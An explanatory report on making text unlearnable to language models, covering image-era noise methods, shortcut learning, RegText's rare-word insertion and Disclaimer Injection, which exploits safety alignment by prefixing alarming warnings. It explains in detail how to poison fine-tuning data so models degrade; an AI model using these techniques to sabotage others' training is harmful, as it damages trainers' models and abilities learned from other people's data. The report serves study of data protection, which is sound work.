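# Can data owners make their text unlearnable to language models, and should they?

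## What would it mean for text to be unlearnable?

Unlearnable text is text that someone has altered before release so that a language model trained on it performs poorly on clean text of the same kind, while people can still read it. It is one of several methods for people who want their writing to be read but not used for training. Some of these methods aim to stop a model from learning from the text, some hide a mark that can later reveal its use, and some aim to harm the model trained on it. A website can already ask automated collectors to stay away, but the request restrains only those who choose to honour it. Altering the text is appealing mainly because it does not require their cooperation.

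In this report, the data owner is whoever controls a text before release and decides whether to protect it. This can be an author, a publisher, a platform, or sometimes an AI developer. The trainer is whoever collects the text and trains a model on it, with or without permission.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" only 0.08. In training, the model runs over real text and a program checks which token actually came next. It then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that token. With natural logarithms, "all" would cost about 0.82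 and "that" about 2.53. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and a procedure called gradient descent shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Nobody has to label the training text, because it contains its own right answers, so ordinary web pages are worth collecting. This also limits what an owner can interfere with, because a text affects the model only through the weight changes its tokens cause. The owner cannot stop the training, but may be able to change the text so that the model lowers its loss by learning something useless. If a planted word always accompanies a certain answer, the model can lower its loss by relying on that word, and may learn less from the rest of the text. Researchers call this a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts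 the right answer in the training data but not outside it.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses a vast general corpus. Dolma, an open English corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, holds three trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller chosen dataset, such as legal or medical text. A data owner can have much more influence over fine-tuning than over pretraining. Someone who publishes ten thousand exam questions may control every example in a fine-tuning set, but the same questions would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

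Fine-tuning doesn't have to update all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. Where a layer has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA. The product BA has the same shape as W, but B and A are thin matrices that together have far fewer numbers to train. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Such additions, often called adapters, made fine-tuning cheap enough for many more people to do. They also mean that a data owner has to guess whether a protected text will be used to train a whole model or only an adapter.

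### Learning a pattern, memorising a text

When training lowers a model's loss on a document, the model may have learned something general, such as how contracts are worded, or it may have memorized that particular document. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) consider a training example that gives the value of 2<sup>100</sup>, a 31-digit number. If a model later produces the number, the output alone does not show whether the model stored it or can do the arithmetic.

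Their solution is to measure memorisation by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. Part of that saving comes from general knowledge, so they subtract the saving from a reference model that approximates such text in general. What remains is the information that the trained model holds about this text in particular. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds at larger sizes, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, so it could hold only a little information specific to most pages.

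Some texts leave a fainter trace in a model than others. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that verbatim reproduction rises with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the length of the passage used to prompt it. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a much-copied poem than a forum post that appeared once.

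An owner can use membership inference to guess from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. In the simplest test, an unusually low loss on the text suggests that the model was trained on it. But predictable prose has a low loss even when the model was not trained on it, so stronger tests compare the model with reference models, some trained with the text and some without it.

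Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well membership inference could work. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Under ordinary conditions, with one pass through the data, AUC stayed below 0.7. They also found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the ease of extracting a text from the model, so a failed test does not prove that the model cannot reproduce the text.

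A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a single reading. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, after inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They used the developer's original run, identical except for the inserted documents, as the reference. Even with this near-perfect comparison, which no real owner would have, their test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Training on a collection was far easier to detect. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, though it took 87 pairs when the only reference was the published model from before that stage.

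One of their side findings shows both kinds of learning. Scientific papers they had not inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Inserting a particular paper added about 0.023 to the shift it shared with its partner. The model had gained more from seeing papers of that kind than from seeing that particular paper, and preventing one gain would not automatically prevent the other.

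### What an owner might want

Owners who object to training may want quite different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In the strict sense, text is unlearnable for a particular task. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) calls a dataset unlearnable if a model fine-tuned on it fits the training data well but fails on clean test data, while the text keeps its meaning. A trainer who watches only the training loss will therefore see nothing wrong. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) requires a probability of at least 1 − α that the model's score on clean test data does not exceed a low ceiling τ. Ideally α and τ are small for every training method anyone might use, but an owner can test only a few and hope that the others give similar results. Zhang and colleagues add that even when the score is low, a small further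 change to the weights may restore the missing ability.

Other owners care about one document. A patient may not mind if a model gets better at medicine, as long as it can't reproduce her record. In *ExpShield*, Liu, Tran and colleagues pursue this goal and say explicitly that they are not trying to make the model worse. This kind of protection can succeed even if the model learns medicine well, while a model that fails a medical exam may still leak a record.

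Proving that a text was used for training is a separate goal from making it unlearnable. A data watermark, a random mark hidden in published text, doesn't stop anyone from training a model on the text or the model from learning it, but the owner can test for the mark afterwards.

And some would like the trainer to suffer for it. Poisoning means placing text in training data in order to damage or change a model. Its boundary with unlearnable text is thinner than the names suggest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, concede the likeness to poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance, and rest the distinction on intent: the one protects, the other sabotages. That may do for judging people, but it is of little help in judging a method, because the same altered text could come from either motive. The effect on the model is a better guide. (Backdoors, a kind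 of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears, are easier to tell apart, since they leave ordinary performance intact.)

All of this concerns training. Some protections apply only when a user pastes a text into a model's prompt. *Silent Guardian* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) alters a text so that a model given it in a prompt ends its reply before writing anything. In some configurations this worked almost every time. But prompting does not change a model's weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and making a model end its reply does not prevent training on the text. If a trainer puts the altered text into a corpus, its tokens contribute to the loss like any others.

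### The contest between owner and trainer

As *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes, the owner has only one chance to protect the text, before releasing it. Until then, the owner controls the text completely and can experiment on a surrogate, an openly available model that stands in for the trainer's. But the owner does not know which model the trainer will use, how the trainer will train it, or what other data the trainer will include.

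People must also still be able to use the altered text, and researchers disagree about what that requires. Zhao and colleagues let a model rewrite the text as long as an automatic measure rates its meaning as close to the original. Liu and colleagues require every original character to stay in place and allow only invisible additions. A paraphrase may be good enough for exam questions, but it would defeat the purpose of publishing a poem or a contract.

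How hard the trainer will fight back is the assumption on which most claims of protection depend. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trainer:

- A conservative trainer obeys opt-out signals, the machine-readable statements that a text is not for training. The owner needs no further protection here.
- A moderate trainer ignores such signals but makes no attempt to remove protection.
- An aggressive trainer looks for protection and tries to strip it out or train around it, which this reference calls adaptive training.

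ExpShield is designed for the moderate trainer. It argues that misuse usually comes from negligence, and that removing the protection cleanly takes effort and risks legal trouble. Zhao and colleagues assume a much stronger opponent, who knows that the text may be protected and can paraphrase it, dilute it with clean text from elsewhere, or use training methods designed to resist tampering.

Someone collecting the web in bulk is plausibly a moderate trainer, but the line between moderate and aggressive is not firm. Developers routinely filter pages for quality and remove duplicates and boilerplate. A trainer who deletes odd characters or hidden markup just to tidy the data could undo a protection without knowing it exists. Evidence that a method works on an unsuspecting trainer is therefore useful, but it does not show that the method survives routine data cleaning.

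### How much of the gain does protection withhold?

Papers on unlearnable text usually report how many points protection takes off a model's score. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model stood to gain. The comparison needs the zero-shot score, which is what the model scores on the task before any fine-tuning on it. From this one can work out the gain withheld:

$$\text{gain withheld} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{protected score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{zero-shot score}}$$

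The measure is this reference's own, not a standard one. Suppose a model scores 60 before fine-tuning, 80 after fine-tuning on the clean text and 65 after fine-tuning on the protected text. The clean text raised the score by 20 points and protection removed 15 of them, so the gain withheld is 75%.

The table compares that invented case with three real ones. Two are from Zhao and colleagues and use the model Qwen3-8B. The third is from Java and colleagues and uses an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B with their method RegText, which inserts rare words into the training examples.

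| Case | Zero-shot | Clean | Protected | Gain withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 80 | 65 | 75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics problems (MATH) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 22% |
| Zhao and colleagues, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 | 411% |
| Java and colleagues, film reviews (IMDb) | 94.7 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 1,000% |

A gain withheld of 100% means the fine-tuned model scores the same as it did zero-shot. The trainer is then where he would have been had the owner never published, which is all that refusing consent could achieve. If the model scores below zero-shot, the text has damaged ability the model acquired from other people's data, whatever the owner intended. On the science questions, the model fell about 41 points below its zero-shot score. A trainer who keeps some clean test questions will notice such damage and can go back to the original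 model.

The percentage can mislead when clean fine-tuning adds little. In the film-review case it added only 2.3 points, so a fall of 23 points becomes 1,000%. Above 100%, the number of points lost below zero-shot is more informative. The zero-shot score can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues record 11.2% for the model Phi-4 on RACE, a reading test with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%. The model was probably answering in the wrong format, so some of its later gain from fine-tuning would have come from learning the format rather than the skill.

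The measure does not work for pretraining, because a model has no useful score before pretraining begins. The trained model has to be compared instead with a second model trained in the same way without the protected text, and few owners could afford to train one.

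## How did the idea begin with images, and why is text harder?

Unlearnable data began with photographs. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted people to be able to post a selfie that looks normal to their friends but contributes nothing to an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. As with text, the owner can alter the picture only before releasing it. The method adds noise to each image, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

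### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Researchers already knew how to compute noise that makes a trained classifier fail. They work out how the loss changes with each pixel and move the pixels in whichever direction raises it. Huang and colleagues did the opposite. Where the loss is close to zero, so is its slope, and an image that the model already classifies with almost no loss therefore hardly changes the weights. They looked for noise that would make every image this easy, using two nested minimisations of the same loss, the min-min objective:

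$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In this formula x<sub>i</sub> is an image, y<sub>i</sub> its class, δ<sub>i</sub> the noise added to it, and f<sub>θ</sub> a surrogate model with weights θ. The limit ε is 8/255, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The inner minimisation finds noise that makes each image easy for the surrogate, and the outer one trains the surrogate on the noisy images. Noise that suits an untrained surrogate may not suit the same surrogate a little later, so the method alternates between the two:

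1. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the images with their current noise. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used ten steps.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, undoing any change beyond the limit. They did this 20 times for each image.
3. Go back to the first step, and stop once the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

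For CIFAR-10, this took about 60% of the time needed to train an ordinary model. A faster version, which computes one noise pattern per class instead of one per image, took about 10%.

A ResNet-18 network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.95% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.93% when each training image carried its own noise, and to 16.42% when all images in a class shared one noise pattern. Guessing would score 10%. If that stands in for the zero-shot score, the two kinds of noise withheld 88% and 92% of the gain from training, respectively. The noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate used to generate it.

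These results depended on protecting every image. When Huang and colleagues added noise to only 80% of the images, the score rose to about 87%. Training on the clean 20% alone would have given 84.3%, so the protected images added little, but the trainer still had a good classifier. Owners could withhold their own contribution, but anyone could still learn the task from other people's images.

A test with faces showed the same limit. Huang and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. A model trained on the dataset recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, against 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the thousands of unprotected people. That ability fell to near chance only when they protected the whole dataset, which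 cut the AUC from 0.998 to 0.532. A pretrained language model is similar because it already has general skills that no single owner's text supplied.

### Noise that teaches the wrong thing

Raising the loss turned out to work as well. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained a classifier on clean images, froze its weights at θ*, and computed error-maximising noise for each training image:

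$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This method needs no alternation because the classifier never changes. A new ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images had 6.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, worse than guessing. In the same test, Huang and colleagues' noise left accuracy at 19.85%. On the face-recognition task, error-maximising noise cut accuracy for protected people to 8%, half the earlier figure.

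Huang and colleagues had tried this kind of noise and found that it had little effect when each image had its own pattern. They computed the noise in 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250, which may explain why their results differed.

The new model classified 99.99% of the noisy images correctly, but only about 6% of the same images without the noise. According to Fowl and colleagues, noise that makes a classifier mistake a dog for a cat adds patterns that the classifier associates with cats, but the picture keeps the label "dog". A model trained on such pictures learns to label those patterns "dog", and later misclassifies clean cats as dogs. The noisy images still contained useful information for training. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled them with the classes the frozen classifier had assigned to them, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

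### Shortcuts

Pushing the loss down and pushing it up both ruin a classifier, which is odd. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the methods had in common. For each of several methods, they trained a simple linear model to predict a picture's class from the added noise alone. The models were right at least 91.5% of the time, and 100% of the time for most of the methods. The same kind of model was right only 49.9% of the time on the clean pictures, so the noise was a much easier clue to the class than the picture was.

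They then made up simple patterns for each class, without a surrogate or optimisation, and these worked about as well. Making them for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, took seconds, while earlier methods had needed dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still uses this principle, designing noise that linear models can easily associate with classes.

This connects the noise to a weakness that neural networks have even without sabotage. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched. Language models also learn such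 shortcuts. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which models used the word "not" to predict negative labels, regardless of what the sentence meant.

A toy case shows the arithmetic for text. Take 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, and add the word "isinglass" to every positive one. An untrained model gives each review a probability of 0.5 of being positive, so its loss is 0.69 per review. Suppose that training leads it to give a score of +5 to reviews that contain the word and −5 to those that don't. The logistic function

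$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

turns these scores z into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss falls to 0.0067. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer (1 for positive, 0 for negative). That gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.0067, so each review now changes the weights about 75 times less than at the start. Words such as "moving" and "dull", which a human reader would go by, have almost no further effect on training.

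Ordinary reviews don't contain "isinglass", so the model gives each a score of −5 and labels it negative. On a balanced test it is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Its average loss rises from 0.69 at the start to about 2.5, because it is confidently wrong about every positive review.

Unlike the toy model, which starts with no knowledge of English, a pretrained model has already learned a great deal of it. Mistral 7B could classify most film reviews correctly before any fine-tuning. A shortcut might stop such a model from improving, but its accuracy would fall to chance only if training overrode what it had already learned.

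### Cloaks for faces and paintings

Two tools from the University of Chicago brought the approach, called cloaking, to ordinary users. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) alters a person's photographs so that a face-recognition model represents them more like photographs of someone else. A model trained on the altered photographs works normally but learns the wrong features for that person, so it fails to recognise them in an unaltered one. The cloaks protected against recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for artists whose style others copy with image generators. It makes a copy of a painting in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, and then computes faint changes that move the original's representation towards the copy's. In a study with 1,156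 artists, participants rated the protection successful about 93% of the time, although other researchers later found ways to remove such changes.

The Glaze team also found that cloaks made for face recognition, including Fawkes, worked poorly against image generators. A face classifier mainly represents what distinguishes one person from another, while a generator has to retain enough information to redraw the whole picture, so shifting its representation by the same amount takes larger changes to the image. The same difficulty may apply to language models, which are also generators.

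### What text lacks

Few researchers have applied the idea to text. Zhang and colleagues compare 55 methods for making data unlearnable, and only three are for text.

One reason is that text does not allow very small changes. A pixel can go from 120 to 121, but there is no word a tiny fraction of the way from "good" to "bad". A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that can vary continuously, but the owner publishes words and has to choose from those that exist. Even a carefully chosen insertion may not reach the model as planned. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) protect pictures together with their accompanying questions. They point out that inserting a string can change how a model splits the neighbouring text into tokens, so they use the calculation only to make a shortlist and run the model on each finished text before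 choosing.

Ordinary prose also has no class labels. The min-min objective needs a right answer y for each image, and the planted word in the toy case works only because it matches a label. A blog post has only tokens to predict, so a planted word becomes one more of them and does little to help predict the thousands of others. Fine-tuning on questions and answers does separate the input from the answer, but the answers are open-ended. Zhao and colleagues note in their work on TextCloak that this leaves no fixed set of classes to tie a cue to. They add that making the training loss small may not do much harm to a large language model anyway, because the model can still use what it learned in pretraining.

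Edits to text are also easier to notice. People don't see a pixel change by 3%, but one wrong word can spoil a sentence or reverse its meaning. Limiting edits to close synonyms preserves the text better but gives the owner fewer ways to plant a pattern.

### Replacing one word at a time

In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) adapted the min-min objective to text by choosing tasks with fixed answers: classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), sorting news articles into four categories (AG-News), and answering questions with phrases from an accompanying passage (SQuAD). They still alternated between training a surrogate and altering the data, but they replaced one word in each text instead of adding noise.

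Trying out every possible substitution would take far too long, so they estimate the effect of each one from the gradient. If the word at position p has embedding e<sub>w</sub> and a possible replacement s has embedding e<sub>s</sub>, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (e_s-e_w)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}L$$

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small movement of the embedding in each direction, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the new word. With two-number embeddings, suppose the original word is at (1, 0), the gradient is (0.2, −0.5) and a candidate is at (0, 1). The difference between the words is (−1, 1), so the predicted change in loss is −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. A candidate at (1, 1) would give −0.5, so the first candidate is better. One pass through the model and one matrix multiplication score every word in the vocabulary at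 every position. In practice they leave out the term for the original word. This doesn't affect the best replacement at a given position, but it can change which position ranks best.

The estimate is crude because swapping one word for another is not a small change. For one untrained model, it predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0004, but the loss actually fell by 0.0098. The estimate reportedly still got the direction generally right, which is enough for ranking candidates.

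For the film reviews, they allowed only replacements with similar embeddings, but words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. In a review that praised a film's "humor and lightness", the search replaced "lightness" with "commander-in-chief". With stricter limits, the synonyms were better but the text was hard to make unlearnable. They dropped the similarity requirement for the other two tasks, partly because it slowed the search too much.

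The surrogates were tiny even for 2023. The one for the two classification tasks had about 3.8 million parameters, and the one for the questions had 2.5 million. In all three tasks, models of the same kinds trained on the altered text did badly on clean text. Surprisingly, substitutions computed from an untrained surrogate were effective in every task, and for reviews and news they worked better than the final substitutions from the full alternating procedure.

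Li, Liu and Gao then found that no substitute word the search chose in that first round appeared in more than one class. In each news category, five words accounted for at least 91% of the substitutions. For the questions, every substitution was within one word of the answer, and five words made up 98% of the substitutions. The gradient search had produced a shortcut much like the "isinglass" of the toy case.

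That suggested designing the patterns by hand. The researchers put an exclamation mark at the end of positive reviews and an at sign at the end of negative ones, and for questions they put a symbol around the answer in the passage. These patterns worked on two models that had not been used to design them, BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). Both were pretrained, so starting with some knowledge of language did not stop the patterns from working, although BERT is only about a seventieth of the size of Qwen3-8B. When the researchers marked only the "World" articles with the letter "a", BERT's accuracy was 1.5% on unmarked "World" articles and 93% on the rest.

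They attribute this to the vanishing gradient. After about 250 training steps on the marked reviews, BERT's weights had almost stopped changing, and they conclude that no information leaks from the text after that point. But the weights did change during the first 250 steps, and some of that change may have come from the reviews themselves. Their test with partly protected data is better evidence. With 95% of the film reviews marked, adding the marked reviews to the clean ones raised accuracy by 1 point. Adding the same reviews unmarked raised it by 6, so marking removed most of the benefit.

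The full search is of little use to an ordinary writer. It requires a model's gradients and a batch of labelled texts, ideally the whole training set, and someone who posts one message at a time has neither. It was also slow, taking about four hours for one round of substitutions in the news articles and more than ten for the questions. Adding a symbol by hand requires no model, but writers have to agree on which symbol to use. If positive reviewers pick theirs at random, the symbols don't predict the label, so the model can't use them as a shortcut. The owners also have to know how the trainer will label their texts. Film reviewers can probably guess the labels, but someone publishing a novel has no such classes to mark with symbols.

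## Can fine-tuning on protected text be made to fail?

The punctuation marks that Li and colleagues added to film reviews worked against BERT, but the models people fine-tune today are far larger and have learned much more before fine-tuning begins. Three newer methods are meant for these models. RegText inserts rare words into each text, Disclaimer Injection puts an alarming sentence in front of it, and TextCloak uses another language model to rewrite it.

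All three work on examples with an input and an answer, such as a review and its rating or a question and its solution. The owner alters only the input. In this kind of fine-tuning, the loss is usually computed only on the answer's tokens, so the altered words matter only if they affect how the model predicts the answer.

### RegText: rare words that give away the label

Java and colleagues begin with a shortcut that already exists in real reviews. Critics mostly praise Christopher Nolan's films, so a model may learn to treat the word "Nolan" as a sign of a positive review. It will then misread a negative review of a Nolan film as positive. RegText finds such words in the owner's dataset and inserts more of them.

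The method has to separate such words from those that really express an opinion, like "good", and from those that say nothing about the label, like "movie". It gives each word w a score for each label y:

$$\text{score}(w,y)=\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^k}{p(w)\,p(y)}-\lambda\log_2(1+F_w)$$

Here p(w,y) is the share of all words in the dataset that are w in a text with label y, p(w) is the share that are w in any text, and p(y) is the share that are in texts with label y. F<sub>w</sub> is the number of times w occurs. With k = 1, the fraction gives the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the word and the label occur together than they would by chance. That measure favours words that occur only once, so Java and colleagues set k to 3. They set λ, the strength of the penalty for common words, to 2.

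Suppose a dataset has 10,000 words, 5,000 of them in positive reviews. "Nolan" occurs four times, always in positive reviews, so p(w,y) and p(w) are both 0.0004 and p(y) is 0.5. The logarithm of the fraction is about −21.6. Subtracting the penalty of 2 log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 4.6, gives a score of about −26.2.

| Word | Uses | Uses in positive reviews | Log of the fraction | Penalty | Score |
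|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nolan" | 4 | 4 | −21.6 | 4.6 | −26.2 |
| "good" | 200 | 150 | −11.5 | 15.3 | −26.8 |
| A word used once | 1 | 1 | −25.6 | 2.0 | −27.6 |
| "movie" | 300 | 150 | −12.1 | 16.5 | −28.6 |

"Nolan" comes out on top, as intended, but rarity is not really the reason. With k = 3 and λ = 2, the formula can be rearranged. If c is the number of times the word occurs under the label, N is the total number of words and F<sub>y</sub> is the number under the label, then

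$$\text{score}=-\log_2(N F_y)+3\log_2\frac{c}{F_w}+2\log_2\frac{F_w}{1+F_w}$$

The part with N is the same for every word under a given label, and the part on the right is close to zero unless the word is very rare. So the ranking depends mostly on c/F<sub>w</sub>, the share of a word's uses that fall under one label. A word that occurred 200 times, all in positive reviews, would score −25.6 and rank above "Nolan". RegText tends to pick uncommon words because common ones seldom appear under only one label.

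Java and colleagues explain the choice differently. In information theory, a rare event carries more information than a common one, and they argue that rare words therefore have a stronger influence on training. In a small sentiment classifier, they found that more frequent words receive a smaller total gradient. But a word that RegText has inserted into every negative review is no longer rare. A simpler explanation of the effect is that the inserted word always appears with the same label, as in the "isinglass" example in the previous section.

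RegText picks the highest-scoring words for each label and inserts them at random positions in every text longer than ten words. Java and colleagues used one word per label for film reviews (IMDb) and for news articles in four categories (AG News). They used ten for Polarity, a mixture of tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting insults. They report inserting one word per hundred, but their samples contain more. For example, a 25-word sports item contains "piston" twice. RegText needs no model and took 27 seconds to process about 18,000 examples.

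They then fine-tuned six models on the clean and the altered datasets. The table gives the gain withheld, worked out from their scores.

| Model | IMDb | AG News | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, instruction-tuned | 364% | 187% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 94% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 106% | 88% | 204% |
| Mistral 7B | 137% | 139% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 1,000% | 224% | 53% |
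| GPT-4o mini | 166% | 72% | 49% |

In half of the 18 cases the figure is above 100%, so the model performed worse after fine-tuning than before. (An appendix gives a lower protected score for Llama 3.1 8B on Polarity, which would raise its 60% to 76%.) The method also worked on GPT-4o mini, a commercial model whose weights are not public. Nothing looked wrong during training. Almost every model classified the altered film reviews and news articles perfectly, and most did slightly better on them than on the clean versions.

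The protection was much weaker on Polarity. Mistral 7B gained 50.6 points from the clean data and 42.5 from the protected data. Its zero-shot score was only 15.4%, even though most of the tests offer a choice between two answers, so much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. Odd words in the input may not prevent that. Java and colleagues also note that models without instruction tuning must learn the format as well as the task. The Polarity tests also used different tasks from those in the training data, so a word tied to a label in one training task was less relevant to the tests.

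Part of the effect came from inserting words at all, whichever words they were. On Polarity, Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.3 points from clean data, 20.3 with randomly chosen words inserted and 12.5 with RegText's words. For the instruction-tuned version, the changes were +7.3, +2.9 and −7.5. RegText's choice of words clearly added to the effect, but inserting random words removed 35% of the gain for the first model and 61% for the instruction-tuned version.

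*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) provides separate evidence that models of this size pick up planted associations. Researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on reviews selected so that any review mentioning ambiance had a high rating. Its accuracy fell when they tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. They had also added tags to the prompts that made the association easier to learn, so the model had more help than it would get from a stray word in a review.

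Java and colleagues also compared RegText with the word substitution of Li and colleagues, which barely lowered most scores. But the comparison was lopsided. Because the substitutions are slow to compute, Java and colleagues altered only about 2% of the film reviews and 3% of the news articles, and any method would do badly with the rest left clean.

RegText's additions are easy to see, although a reader can still follow the altered film reviews. One review has the sentence "Watch boll ELVIS's skin change color throughout the film", where "boll" is presumably the director Uwe Boll. A news item describes Chechen separatists as "largely karzai self-sustaining". Java and colleagues call the insertions imperceptible because automatic measures rated the altered texts as very similar in meaning to the originals. Their figure for new grammatical errors in film reviews changed from 4.0% in the preprint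 to 15.9% in the published paper.

### Disclaimer Injection: a warning before every question

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, as part of what they call alignment. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, try to use this safety training to protect data. They place a warning before each question in a dataset. They expect the warning to trigger the processing that normally handles dangerous requests, and they expect this processing to interfere with learning the task.

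GPT-5.1 writes 50 warnings of 50 to 100 characters each in a severe, formal tone, and a program puts a randomly chosen one before each question. The owner needs no access to the trainer's model. In the published example, the question "What happens if you rub an old lamp?" follows the sentence "This product may cause serious injury if used without professional guidance." In their preprint, Zhang and Sun had instead used "Here we list ways to create an acid rain locally," which is not a disclaimer and which any reader would notice.

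They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on four sets of factual questions. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each of Llama's test answers agreed with the reference answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy after clean text | Accuracy after protected text | Points lost | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 63.4 | 38.4 | 25.0 | 39% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61.0 | 41.5 | 19.5 | 32% |
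| FreshQA (facts that change) | 39.7 | 4.0 | 35.7 | 90% |
| SimpleQuestions (single facts) | 55.3 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 52% |

The HotpotQA score falls 39%, from 63.4 with clean text to 38.4 with protected text. Both the preprint and the published version describe this as a 65% drop, but 65% is how much higher the clean score is than the protected one.

These are large losses, and Zhang and Sun found similar ones in other models, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters. But they don't give zero-shot scores, so we can't tell how much of the usual gain from fine-tuning their method prevented. A model would have learned nothing from the protected text if it already scored 38% on HotpotQA before fine-tuning, but quite a lot if it started at 20%. They also compared their method only with two weak baselines, and not with RegText. Other researchers had designed both baselines to fool models that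 were already trained, and neither lowered HotpotQA scores by more than about two points.

#### Do the warnings work by triggering safety processing?

Zhang and Sun offer two kinds of evidence that they do. They first trained a small neural network to tell hazardous inputs from ordinary ones using only the language model's internal representations, and it was correct about 91% of the time. This shows that the model represents the two kinds of input differently, but it probably also represents recipes differently from football reports.

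Their other evidence concerns the model's layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the internal representation. To measure how much layer l matters, they run the model once as usual and once with that layer skipped. They then compare the two sets of probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\xi(l,t)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{p^{(-l)}(v)}$$

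Here p(v) is the probability of token v at step t with every layer in place, and p<sup>(−l)</sup>(v) is its probability with layer l skipped. If skipping the layer leaves these probabilities unchanged, the result is zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If skipping a layer makes both 0.5, the effect of that layer is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

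Zhang and Sun found that some layers had almost no effect in a model fine-tuned on clean text but a consistent effect in one fine-tuned on protected text, even when both models received the same ordinary question. After they copied these layers from the protected-text model into the clean-text model, the clean-text model also failed at the task, though it still handled unrelated questions much as before.

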